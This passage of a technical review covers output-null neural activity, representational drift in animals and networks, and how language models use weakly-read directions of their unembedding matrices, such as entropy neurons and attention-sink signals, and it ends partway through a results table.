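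Lebedev's worry about gaze seems less pressing here, since a mouse doesn't have to look away from a target to lick a spout. His worry about regression still applies, because matching a region's activity to that of the licking nuclei does not show that the region's activity affects the nuclei, particularly when the region is many connections away.

### An experiment with a known readout

In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by choosing the readout themselves. Three monkeys controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface, in which a computer converted the recorded activity of 85 to 94 units in motor cortex into cursor movement. Hennig and colleagues reduced this activity to the ten dimensions that captured most of the variation shared among the units. Two of the ten set the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and the other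 eight had no effect on it.

When the readout is known, as in an artificial network, the division between output-potent and output-null activity doesn't depend on a regression, and a shared input can't be mistaken for a connection. Experimenters can also change the readout and observe what happens to the activity. Partway through each session, Hennig and colleagues switched to a second mapping, which made different dimensions output-potent, and gave the monkeys several hundred trials to learn it. They then tested six hypotheses about the output-null activity under the new mapping, using activity recorded under the old one where needed.

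For each hypothesis, the researchers compared predicted and observed histograms of activity in the eight null dimensions for eight directions of cursor movement. An error of 0 per cent means the histograms match perfectly, and 100 per cent means they do not overlap. Because the data were limited, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7 per cent.

| Hypothesis | How the brain selects output-null activity | Error |
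|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | It uses the fewest spikes that produce the movement | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Any physiologically possible value is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | It stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | It draws from all earlier activity, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
| Persistent strategy | It reuses the old pattern for that direction and corrects only the potent part | 17.4% |
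| Fixed distribution | It draws from earlier activity that had the same potent part | 13.4% |

The fixed-distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions. It implies that producing a certain potent pattern changes which null patterns are likely, even though the null patterns don't affect the cursor.

Some dimensions were potent under the first mapping but null under the second. The variance in these dimensions fell only slightly after the change. It should have fallen sharply if the brain saved spikes wherever they had no effect, and grown if the brain stopped controlling these dimensions.

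Kao and Hennequin, in *Null Ain't Dull*, suggest a reason. Strong connections within motor cortex make some patterns of activity easier to produce than others. If the inputs that drive motor cortex have limited energy, its activity will stay within these easier patterns whichever directions the readout uses.

Because of this coupling, a probe that reads only the output-potent dimensions may reveal more about the null dimensions than the algebra suggests. Correlations had the same effect for Lee and Kondor's bank of probes. But learning the coupling in the monkeys required recordings of all ten dimensions, and it predicted the distribution of null activity, not its value at each moment. A change that moved only the null activity and broke the coupling would not show up in the two potent dimensions.

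Even when the readout is known, there is some uncertainty about which activity the brain treats as null. A monkey learns the mapping by trial and error and may learn it imperfectly, so Hennig and colleagues based their main results on an estimate of the monkey's internal model of the mapping. Using the actual mapping gave similar results. "Null" also means only that the activity did not affect the cursor. The monkeys' arms did not move, so all ten dimensions were null for the arm, and other brain areas may have been using any of them.

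### Drift over days and weeks

Hennig and colleagues studied changes over an hour or two. Over days and weeks, the activity that encodes a familiar task can change considerably while the animal performs as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. One proposed explanation for the stable behaviour is that the drift happens in the null space of whatever reads the activity.

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from mice running through a virtual maze. The recordings came from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Within two weeks, 60 per cent of the neurons with strong preferences for a location had changed their preferences. A linear decoder fitted on a single day could estimate the mouse's position to within about 47 centimetres in a maze 4.5 metres long, compared with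 about 1.5 metres for guessing. The same decoder was less accurate on other days, and its accuracy fell further as the number of days in between increased.

A fixed probe detected the drift even though the mice's behaviour was stable, so some of the drift lay outside the probe's null space. A probe refitted each day would have shown little change in accuracy.

Rule and colleagues measured how strongly it overlapped with the directions that encode the task. Let Δμ be the change between days in the average activity at one place in the maze, and let Σ be a matrix that describes how activity varies as the mouse moves through the maze, with largest eigenvalue λ. They computed

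φ² = ΔμᵀΣΔμ / (|Δμ|²λ),

took the square root and rescaled it so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the drift lies exactly along the strongest coding direction. The average was 0.15, and purely random drift would exceed about 0.07 only 5 per cent of the time. When Σ instead described the variation between repeated runs at the same place, the average was 0.36. Drift thus followed the population's ordinary noise more than it followed the coding directions, but it overlapped with the coding directions more than random drift would. These figures are not the fractions of drift inside and outside the null space, which the study does not report.

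A single decoder fitted to all the days together still did only slightly worse than separate daily decoders, and much better than it would have done with random drift. A likely explanation is that the drift kept to a limited set of directions, which a decoder fitted to many days could learn to avoid. For three of the four mice, Rule and colleagues matched the decoder's performance by restricting simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total.

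The remaining drift would eventually ruin any fixed readout, so the researchers calculated how much the readout would have to change to keep up. Changing the weights by 12 to 25 per cent per session was enough to match the daily decoders. A simple learning rule that adjusted each weight according to the latest error tracked the drift with changes of about 10 per cent a day, whereas random drift would have required 93 per cent. In a larger population of 1,238 neurons, pooled from several mice, the change needed fell below 4 per cent. A brain could therefore let activity drift in the null space and compensate for the rest, though these calculations don't show that it does.

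Rule and colleagues also acknowledge that a decoder may use different directions from those that other brain areas read. Drift that degrades the decoder might have no effect on the mouse's own readout, and the reverse is also possible.

How quickly a fixed probe fails also depends on what it is meant to detect. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, classifiers trained on the first day of a five-day experiment stayed accurate longer when decoding the animal's surroundings or the outcome of a trial than when decoding the animal's choice of movement. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in parietal and visual cortex does not follow a Gaussian random walk, in which many small changes accumulate. They showed that if drift instead comes in abrupt jumps, each affecting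 a few neurons, an adaptive readout can use this pattern to stay more stable.

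## How far can representations change while outputs stay the same?

Recordings from mice show that neural activity can drift while behaviour stays stable, but they don't show how far it could drift before behaviour changed. We can calculate this for a simple artificial network. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every set of weights that solves a given task equally well in a two-layer linear network. They found that the hidden representation can take almost any form.

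### The weights that implement one function

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a readout W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, consider the exchange

W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

This is a compensated change, with Q in the role that A played earlier.

An invertible matrix can't change how many dimensions the hidden activity occupies, so the exchange alone doesn't produce every solution. Some solutions also carry information that the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues therefore sort input directions into those that matter for the task, those that vary in the training data but don't matter, and those that never occur in the data. A network can pass the irrelevant directions to its hidden layer as long as the resulting activity lies in the null space of the readout W₂, which maps it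 to zero. The derivation holds for any training data and any learning algorithm, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

The paper's smallest example has two inputs, one hidden unit, one output and a single training example. Suppose the training input is x = (1, 0), the target is 4, the hidden unit's input weights are a and b, and the readout weight is c. The output is ca, so any weights with ca = 4 solve the task. The weight b can be any number because the second input is zero. The hidden activity is a, which can be any nonzero number if c = 4/a.

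Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution by what else the weights minimise. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | Weights in the example | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | ca = 4, any b | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | ca = 4, b = 0 | Almost free |
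| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | a = c = ±2, any b | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | a = c = ±2, b = 0 | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

With one hidden unit, the representations in the last two classes can change only in sign. With more units, the whole representation can rotate, but the dot product between any two inputs' representations stays the same. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific because the training data determine all the dot products, which together form the similarity matrix. They call the representations in the first two classes task-agnostic.

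Solutions in the two minimum-norm classes have no activity in the null space of W₂, because such activity would enlarge the hidden activity and the weights that produce it without improving the output. Their representations can therefore change only if the readout changes too. In the other two classes, representations can also change within the null space while the readout stays fixed.

### A random walk and two elephants

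Braun and colleagues simulated drift by moving networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs through the set of solutions in random walks of 100 steps. At the start of each walk, they fitted a linear decoder to predict the targets from the hidden activity, then kept its weights fixed. The decoder's error rose quickly, although the network's outputs on the training examples never changed.

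In the minimum-norm classes, the decoder equals the network's initial readout, since both are the smallest matrix that maps the initial representations to the outputs. The decoder's failure therefore shows that the walk did not stay in that readout's null space.

Scores that compare representations were also unreliable. During walks among least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. A shorter version of the work by Braun and colleagues reports that the scores were statistically significant at some points and not at others. Between two networks from the same minimum-norm class, the scores stayed constant.

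Braun and colleagues showed how freely the representation can vary by choosing weights that made the hidden activity form a picture of an elephant. The network had 16 hidden units and learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories, such as a pea among vegetables, plants and living things. Giving each item its own position takes all 16 dimensions of the hidden layer, so the readout has no null space and the elephant is entirely a compensated change.

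Braun and colleagues then did the same in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The activity of these units for 1,024 training images forms a square grid of numbers. They used optimisation to reshape this grid into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. The network's outputs could still change, because the predicted digit stays the same as long as its score remains the highest of the ten. Predictions for new images could also change. With ten outputs, the readout's null space has at least 1,014 dimensions, so much of the change in hidden activity could have been in the null space. Braun and colleagues don't report how much was.

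Other transformations preserve the outputs of a ReLU network exactly, and only some of them change the output of a fixed probe.

| Transformation | Kind of change | Score of a fixed probe on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons along with their outgoing weights | Compensated | Usually changes, because the probe's weights now apply to the wrong neurons |
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by α | Compensated | That neuron's contribution is multiplied by α |
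| Copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | Compensated | Stays the same, because the probe has no weight for the copy |
| Add neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero | Null-space | Stays the same, because the probe has no weights for the new neurons |
| Change the response to input directions that never occur in the data | None on the training data | Stays the same |

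A probe fitted *after* someone adds the extra neurons may assign them nonzero weights. If the neurons' incoming weights later change, the probe's score can change even though the network's output cannot.

### What limits the freedom

Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which is surprising if almost any representation would work. Braun and colleagues looked for a possible advantage of task-specific representations.

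In a two-layer linear network, the output for any input depends only on the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁, so accuracy on new data doesn't show how the network divides the computation between its layers. The effect of input noise also depends only on this product. Noise with variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Least-squares solutions minimise this term but leave the hidden representation almost unconstrained.

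Noise in the weights is different because the hidden activity multiplies any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer's output. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows in proportion to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs. In the one-unit example this sum is a² + c², which is 8 when both weights are 2, 17 when they are 1 and 4, and about 64 when they are 8 and 0.5. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum, so a network that has to withstand noisy weights needs a task-specific representation.

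In simulations with ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starting points, input noise harmed altered networks more than the originals only when their responses to unobserved input directions had been changed. Weight noise harmed networks with rescaled, copied or extra neurons more than the originals, although copying did less harm than the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error.

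Representations can rotate freely even in the most robust solutions. Rotation preserves the similarities between inputs but changes the directions that a fixed probe depends on. Braun and colleagues suggest that the resemblance between networks may come from training that favours small weights, but such training would still allow rotations that make an old probe useless.

In nonlinear networks, the similarities between representations may also change while the outputs stay the same. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU neurons that encode a position on a circle. When the neurons' preferred positions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the representations of 0 and 90 degrees are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which have a dot product of 0. Shifting all the preferred positions by 45 degrees changes these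 representations to (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the position perfectly in both cases if its weights change to match the shift.

A refitted probe can detect this shift, which no rotation of the representation produces. Adding the first and third neurons gives the absolute value of the horizontal coordinate before the shift, but no linear combination of the four neurons gives it exactly afterwards. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that continued training can make such codes drift, along with their similarity matrix.

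Lee and Kondor's theorems limit how much the final-layer representations of two language models can differ when the models' logits (the output scores before the softmax) are equal or close. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for close logits. They also show that the representations can be very different when only the probabilities are close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because a large change in the logit of a very unlikely token barely affects this measure.

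Nielsen and colleagues prove that if every probability is at least τ, the mean squared distance between logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. In a model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The bound therefore barely constrains the representations, even when the divergence is only 0.001.

The difference also appeared in experiments where "student" image classifiers were trained to imitate a "teacher". Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities lost much of the linear structure that lets probes recover concepts from the teacher, while those trained to match its logits kept more of it. Refitted probes can therefore reveal differences between networks with similar predictions, at least when the networks' representations aren't related by an invertible linear map.

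### Why predicting performance isn't enough

Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, review theories in which a few internal quantities predict how a network's performance develops throughout training. They point out that these summaries miss some internal changes by construction. Tracking such quantities therefore may not fully avoid these problems.

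One example is a single-layer classifier with weights w that learns to imitate another with weights w*. For random inputs, its error on new data depends only on the length of w and on the overlap w·w*. If w* = (1, 0, 0), the weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have the same length and overlap, so they give the same error. The difference between them, (0, 0.6, −0.6), lies in the null space of the projection onto w*.

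In some theories of wide, deep networks, the summaries include each layer's similarity matrix, which stays the same when the layer rotates. The matrix would change if activity were added in the readout's null space, so which changes go undetected depends on the summary. Measurements that fully predict a network's performance can still miss a complete reorganisation of its neurons. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues regard these invariances as useful for explaining how behaviour can stay stable while representations drift, but they acknowledge that the summaries limit which aspects of a representation a researcher can study.

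### Drift during continued training

Braun and colleagues mapped the solutions but did not examine which ones training reaches, or whether a trained network moves between them. One reason a network can move is that its weights keep updating after it reaches its best performance. Pashakhanloo (2025) studied this case in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, using networks that updated after each new example.

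One of these networks was a linear autoencoder, which compresses n inputs into p hidden units and then reconstructs the inputs. It keeps the p directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest, which are irrelevant to its task. Single examples still vary somewhat in the discarded directions, and training on the resulting errors disturbs the weights. Most of these disturbances die out, but some accumulate as a slow rotation of the hidden layer. The weights before and after that layer rotate together, so the rotation doesn't change the network's output.

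If the retained directions have variance 1 and each discarded direction has a much smaller variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

η³λ²(p − 1)(n − p)/32,

where η is the learning rate. Doubling λ makes the drift four times as fast, and halving the learning rate makes it eight times slower. With three hidden units, going from five inputs to 23 speeds it up tenfold. If the discarded directions had no variance at all, this drift would stop.

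Pashakhanloo saw the rotation in an autoencoder that compressed MNIST images into two hidden units. He also trained a small nonlinear network to output a position on a circle. Its hidden neurons gradually changed their preferred positions while the network's similarity matrix stayed stable, and drift was again faster with more irrelevant variation. The formula applies only to linear networks with small learning rates, so we can't use it to predict how fast a language model would drift.

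Representations also drift when a network learns something new. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks and a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks, one after another. After each task, they presented the same inputs from the first task and compared the network's hidden activity with earlier recordings.

Without protection, both networks quickly forgot their earlier tasks. With replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training, the recurrent network scored at least 95 per cent on almost every task it had learned. Yet the correlation between its activity patterns for the same inputs fell to 0.59 across 17 tasks, the greatest separation. In the image classifier, later layers changed faster than earlier ones. Strongly penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks almost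 froze the image classifier's representations, but the network then learned new tasks poorly.

Si and Qin also combined replay with a penalty for changing the first task's representation. With a stronger penalty, the representation drifted less and the network learned later tasks less well, while accuracy on the first task held up. They note that this doesn't prove that drift helps learning, because the penalty may have restricted the network in other ways. But the result suggests that freezing a model's representations to keep a probe valid could limit what the model can learn.

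Si and Qin don't report how much of the drift lay in the null space of the old readout. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, argue that this share should depend on the training method. With replay, later layers can adjust to compensate for changes in earlier ones. Other methods restrict weight updates to directions that don't interfere with old tasks, so that any drift leaves the old outputs unchanged.

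When a network has neither kind of protection, much of its forgetting seems to occur because nothing compensates for the change in its representations. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) traced the largest part of the lost accuracy to a misalignment between the hidden representation and the readout, and found that only a small part of the information was permanently lost. Ordinary training on a new task evidently doesn't confine its changes to the null space of the old readout, since such changes would have preserved the old outputs.

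### Exchanging readouts between Pythia checkpoints

A language model's representations develop together with its readout, the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by decoding one checkpoint's final hidden states with the unembedding matrices of other checkpoints. It uses Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout their 143,000 training steps. At step 1,000, for example, the one-billion-parameter model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are", but the final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same hidden state, gives "are" a higher score than "is".

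Early in training, the readout lagged behind the hidden states on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The step-1,000 readout predicted the next token from the hidden states of steps 256 and 512 better than those checkpoints' own readouts did, by 1.50 and 0.15 nats per token respectively (a nat is a unit of prediction error). But English made up only 2.3 per cent of the predictions. For English at step 256, the step-1,000 readout was worse than the model's own by 0.73 nats per token, and the best alternative readout improved on the model's own by only 0.05.

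The lag also depends on how fast the readout learns. He et al. trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When the readout learned slowly, the step-512 readout decoded step-256 states 0.91 nats better than the step-256 readout did. When it learned quickly, each checkpoint's own readout decoded its states best. All the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

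Later in Pythia's training, hidden states became more specific to their own readouts. Each checkpoint's states worked best with its own readout or a neighbouring one, and only nearby readouts gave similar predictions. We would expect this if representations and readouts changed together, compensating for each other. But the model was also improving, so its outputs weren't constant, and the experiment can't separate compensation from learning.

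One result suggests that the hidden layer did not rotate freely during training. On 320 prompts testing whether a verb agrees with its subject, the model's own readout at step 1,000 chose the right form 80 per cent of the time. The final readout chose it 92.5 per cent of the time when applied to the same states. If the hidden layer had rotated arbitrarily during the remaining 142,000 steps, the final readout should have been useless on those states. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, its accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. Although the algebra did not require it, the model seems to have kept roughly the same directions for this distinction through most of its training.

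The hidden states also changed in ways that the model's choices didn't yet reflect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 512, a probe refitted at each checkpoint identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93 per cent accuracy, up from 60 per cent before training. The model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance, and none of the intermediate readouts did better. By step 1,000, the model's choices had begun to improve. When the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself", however, the probe's accuracy and the model's rose together.

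## How is activity split at the output layer, and what do language models keep outside its reach?

Pythia's early checkpoints represented whether a subject was singular or plural before they used that information to choose a verb. We usually can't find what else a language model's readout leaves unused by splitting each representation into a row-space part and a null-space part, as we did with the balloon. The unembedding matrix usually has no null space, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the representation has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, a null direction would have to be at right angles to all 50,257 rows of the matrix in a space of only 768 dimensions.

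However, the matrix acts very weakly on some directions, which researchers treat as an effective null space. Since 2024 they have found a surprising amount of activity there, including signals that set a model's confidence. They have also found that a model can hold the later digits of a number in directions that its readout for the current digit does not use.

### Splitting a representation by singular values

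The singular value decomposition of the readout, W = UΣVᵀ, finds the weak directions. The columns of V are d orthogonal directions in representation space, and Σ holds a singular value σᵢ for each, from largest to smallest. Moving a representation a distance of 1 along the i-th direction moves the logits a distance of σᵢ.

A researcher then chooses a cut-off k and collects the last k columns of V in a matrix V₀. The projector P₀ = V₀V₀ᵀ gives the part of a representation h that lies in these weakest directions. Almost all of the readout's output comes from the rest, (I − P₀)h.

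Suppose a model has representations with two coordinates and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in W are (2, 0.01), (−2, 0.01) and (0, −0.02). The singular directions are the two coordinate axes, and the singular values are 2.83 and 0.024. Neither is zero, so W has no null space, but a step along the first axis moves the logits over a hundred times as far as an equal step along the second. With k = 1, the representation (3, 4) splits into (3, 0), which affects the logits strongly, and (0, 4), which barely affects them. The second part can still have a noticeable effect if it is large, since a step of 100 along the second axis would move the logits by about 2.4.

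### Choosing the cut-off and the tokens

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply towards zero around the 755th of 768, so they treated the last 12 directions as the effective null space. For LLaMA2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, they used the last 40, about 1 per cent. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, also studied LLaMA2 models but used the last 5 per cent, about 205 directions in the 7B model. Cancedda called this the dark space, by analogy with dark matter, and some later researchers adopted the name.

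The choice of cut-off affects how to interpret any reported share. A randomly oriented vector has about 10 per cent of its length in a null space of 40 dimensions out of 4,096, but 22 per cent in one of 205. Finding a fifth of a neuron's output there would therefore be notable if the null space had 40 dimensions, but unremarkable if it had 205.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a direction that raises all logits equally also belongs in the null space. Researchers can account for this by subtracting the average row of W from every row before the decomposition. With a full vocabulary, this adds at most one exact null direction, and usually none, because few models have a direction that raises tens of thousands of logits by exactly the same amount.

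If only a few tokens matter, the null space covers nearly all of a model's dimensions. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026), language models chose between four answers, A to D, about what a person was doing. The prompt gave motion-sensor readings, which might indicate walking, and a contradictory claim from the user, such as that they were sitting at a desk. The four answers' rows span at most four dimensions, and raising or lowering all four scores equally doesn't affect the choice. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, activity can therefore change in more than 4,000 of them without affecting which answer the model chooses.

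Zhang and colleagues measured how far each piece of evidence moved the final representation, and what share of that movement's length lay in the answer dimensions. For a random movement in 4,096 dimensions, the share would be about √(4/4095), or 0.031. Across four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, the share was 0.027 to 0.080 for sensor readings and 0.066 to 0.165 for users' claims. The models' answers matched the user's claim about nine times out of ten or more, even though the sensors were right.

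Even with a share of 0.165, 97 per cent of the movement's squared length is in the null part. A change can evidently determine the answer even when the answer's readout doesn't use most of it, so the proportion of a change that is null is a poor guide to whether it will alter the output.

Zhang and colleagues also pushed representations away from the user's answer and towards the sensors' answer. This corrected 80.2 per cent of 802 wrong answers, while random pushes of the same size corrected none. However, the direction of the push came from the difference between the two answers' rows, so it favoured the right answer by construction. The result confirms which directions control the choice, but it doesn't show that the null part contained the right answer.

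### How normalisation breaks the split

So far we have assumed that the model multiplies h by W directly. Modern language models normalise h first. In RMSNorm, the most common method, the model divides h by ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is its length, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Researchers usually fold the learned weights into W, which makes the logits

√d · Wh / ‖h‖.

GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates therefore has no effect on GPT-2's output.

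The length ‖h‖ includes activity in the null space. If that activity grows, the model divides by a larger number, and the part the readout uses shrinks. In the example with three tokens, the representation (3, 0) gives the first token a probability of 0.94. Adding 4 to the second coordinate increases the length from 3 to 5, which multiplies the first coordinate by 3/5 after normalisation and lowers the probability to 0.83. Without normalisation, the same addition would change the probability by less than 0.001. The ranking of the tokens stays the same because the division shrinks all the logits in nearly the same proportion.

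Normalisation also affects which changes a probe detects. A probe with weights (1, 0) lies in the direction that the readout uses, but when applied to h before normalisation, it gives (3, 0) and (3, 4) the same score and misses the fall in confidence. Doubling the whole representation also doubles the probe's score (without its offset), even though the output stays the same. In this example, applying the probe to the normalised vector avoids both errors. Its score falls from 1.41 to 0.85 when the second coordinate grows from 0 to 4, and doesn't change when the whole representation doubles.

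If W had an exact null space, rotating the null part of the activity within that space would not change the output, but lengthening or shortening that part would change the model's confidence.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo and colleagues showed that trained models use this side effect. Each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has a list of output weights, which the model adds to the representation in proportion to the neuron's activity. A few of these neurons had very large output weights but hardly changed the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so if the neurons had been useless, their weights should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues compared the weights with the singular directions and found that nearly all of these neurons' output went into the effective null space.

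Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the neurons acted through normalisation by replacing each neuron's activity with its average and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while holding the number that LayerNorm divides by at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements barely differed. For six of the unusual neurons, called entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.) The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

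These neurons can limit overconfidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated exactly. During the repeat, the model could predict most tokens from the first 100, and the entropy of its predictions fell. When the researchers kept one entropy neuron's activity from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the error when the model was right but prevented very large errors when it was confidently wrong.

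Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons can also affect which answer a model gives. They told models something false, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, answered "English" but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activity.

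Such switches were uncommon. Among Phi-1.5's answers that originally matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5 per cent switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3 per cent when the researchers fixed random neurons. Among answers that had matched the model's knowledge, 0.4 per cent switched. Tighidet and colleagues report the clearest shift towards the prompt in Llama-3-8B, at 6.2 per cent. Entropy neurons in that model had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights do not reliably identify them.

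The same mechanism also turned up with a method that doesn't rely on individual neurons, which might be a misleading unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity from a large collection of directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Some latents are active much more often than intended, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents were flaws of the method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined them in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

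At layer 25, just before the readout, only 0.4 per cent of latents had more than a fifth of their weights in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. Three quarters of these were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of the dense latents at that layer. Removing the activity along some of them changed the model's entropy far more than removing the activity along random latents did. For the pair that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, the effect shrank substantially when they held the normalisation's divisor fixed, as it had for the entropy neurons.

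Other latents in the same space had almost no effect on entropy, so activity in the effective null space doesn't only control confidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of it may be a signal Cancedda had already described.

### A signal for attention, and coordinates that grow without correction

A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one. Attention consists of many units called heads, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. A head with nothing useful to fetch typically puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, because the attention must go somewhere. Whatever the head copies from there should interfere with the prediction as little as possible.

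Cancedda found that LLaMA2 models achieve this through the dark space. In the 13B model, layer 3 adds a very large vector to the first token's representation, and almost all of it lies in the weakest 5 per cent of directions. The vector remains there until the last few layers, which erase it and replace it with a prediction of the second token. Cancedda also found layers in the 7B and 70B models that tend to write into the dark space.

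Removing the dark part of every token's representation after an early layer made the 13B model's predictions much worse. When Cancedda instead kept the dark space and removed the quarter of all directions just above it, after layer 12, the average error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The directions that the readout uses least were thus more important to the model than many that it uses more. Cancedda also swapped the dark parts between different texts. The first token is the same special marker in every text, so the swap left the sink intact but scrambled the dark part of all the other tokens. Including the dark directions in the swap caused no comparable jump in prediction error.

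The first token is also closely linked to massive activations, a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) studied them in three Llama models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and in Qwen3 1.7B. Each model had five to ten such coordinates, and the largest value was 3,920. The researchers wanted to know why later layers don't bring these values back to normal, which they could easily do by subtraction.

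The proposed explanation also involves a null space, but one that belongs to the layers inside the network rather than to the unembedding matrix. Each layer has some matrices that take in the representation and others that add to it. The matrices that take it in give little weight to the massive coordinates, so a layer's output hardly depends on how large those coordinates have become. The other matrices still add to them, so the values can grow from layer to layer without any feedback to correct them.

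These layers are only partly blind to massive coordinates. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues score blindness on a scale where 0.5 means that a matrix gives a coordinate the average squared weight and 1 means that it gives the coordinate none. One of the attention matrices scored between 0.70 and 0.78 at the layer where its blindness was strongest, so it gave massive coordinates roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the average squared weight. Other matrices scored lower.

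The researchers also trained versions of the 1.28B model in which particular matrices could not become blind to the massive activations. The massive activations still appeared, and the other matrices were still blind to them. Keeping the input matrices of the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) from becoming blind reduced the largest value from 2,270 to 681, though part of this reduction may have occurred because those matrices were frozen and could not learn.

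Massive coordinates can distort a probe's score. If a coordinate has a value of 2,000 and a probe gives it a weight of 0.01, a 5 per cent change in that coordinate shifts the score by 1, even if that change barely affects the network's own layers.

### Reliance on the prompt

Cancedda's swap suggested that the dark space does little at tokens other than the first. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions paired with a passage containing a false fact, so that a model could answer from either the passage or memory. In layers 20 to 23, they shuffled the dark parts among all the tokens except the first, then restored each representation to its original length, which rules out the effect of length on confidence at those layers.

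The table gives the share of questions on which each model assigned a higher probability to the expected answer than to the alternative. The expected answer is the one in the passage if the question comes with a passage, and the true answer otherwise. As a control, the researchers shuffled activity in directions with middling singular values, using enough directions to worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text by the same amount.

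| Model and questions | No change | Control directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, false passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
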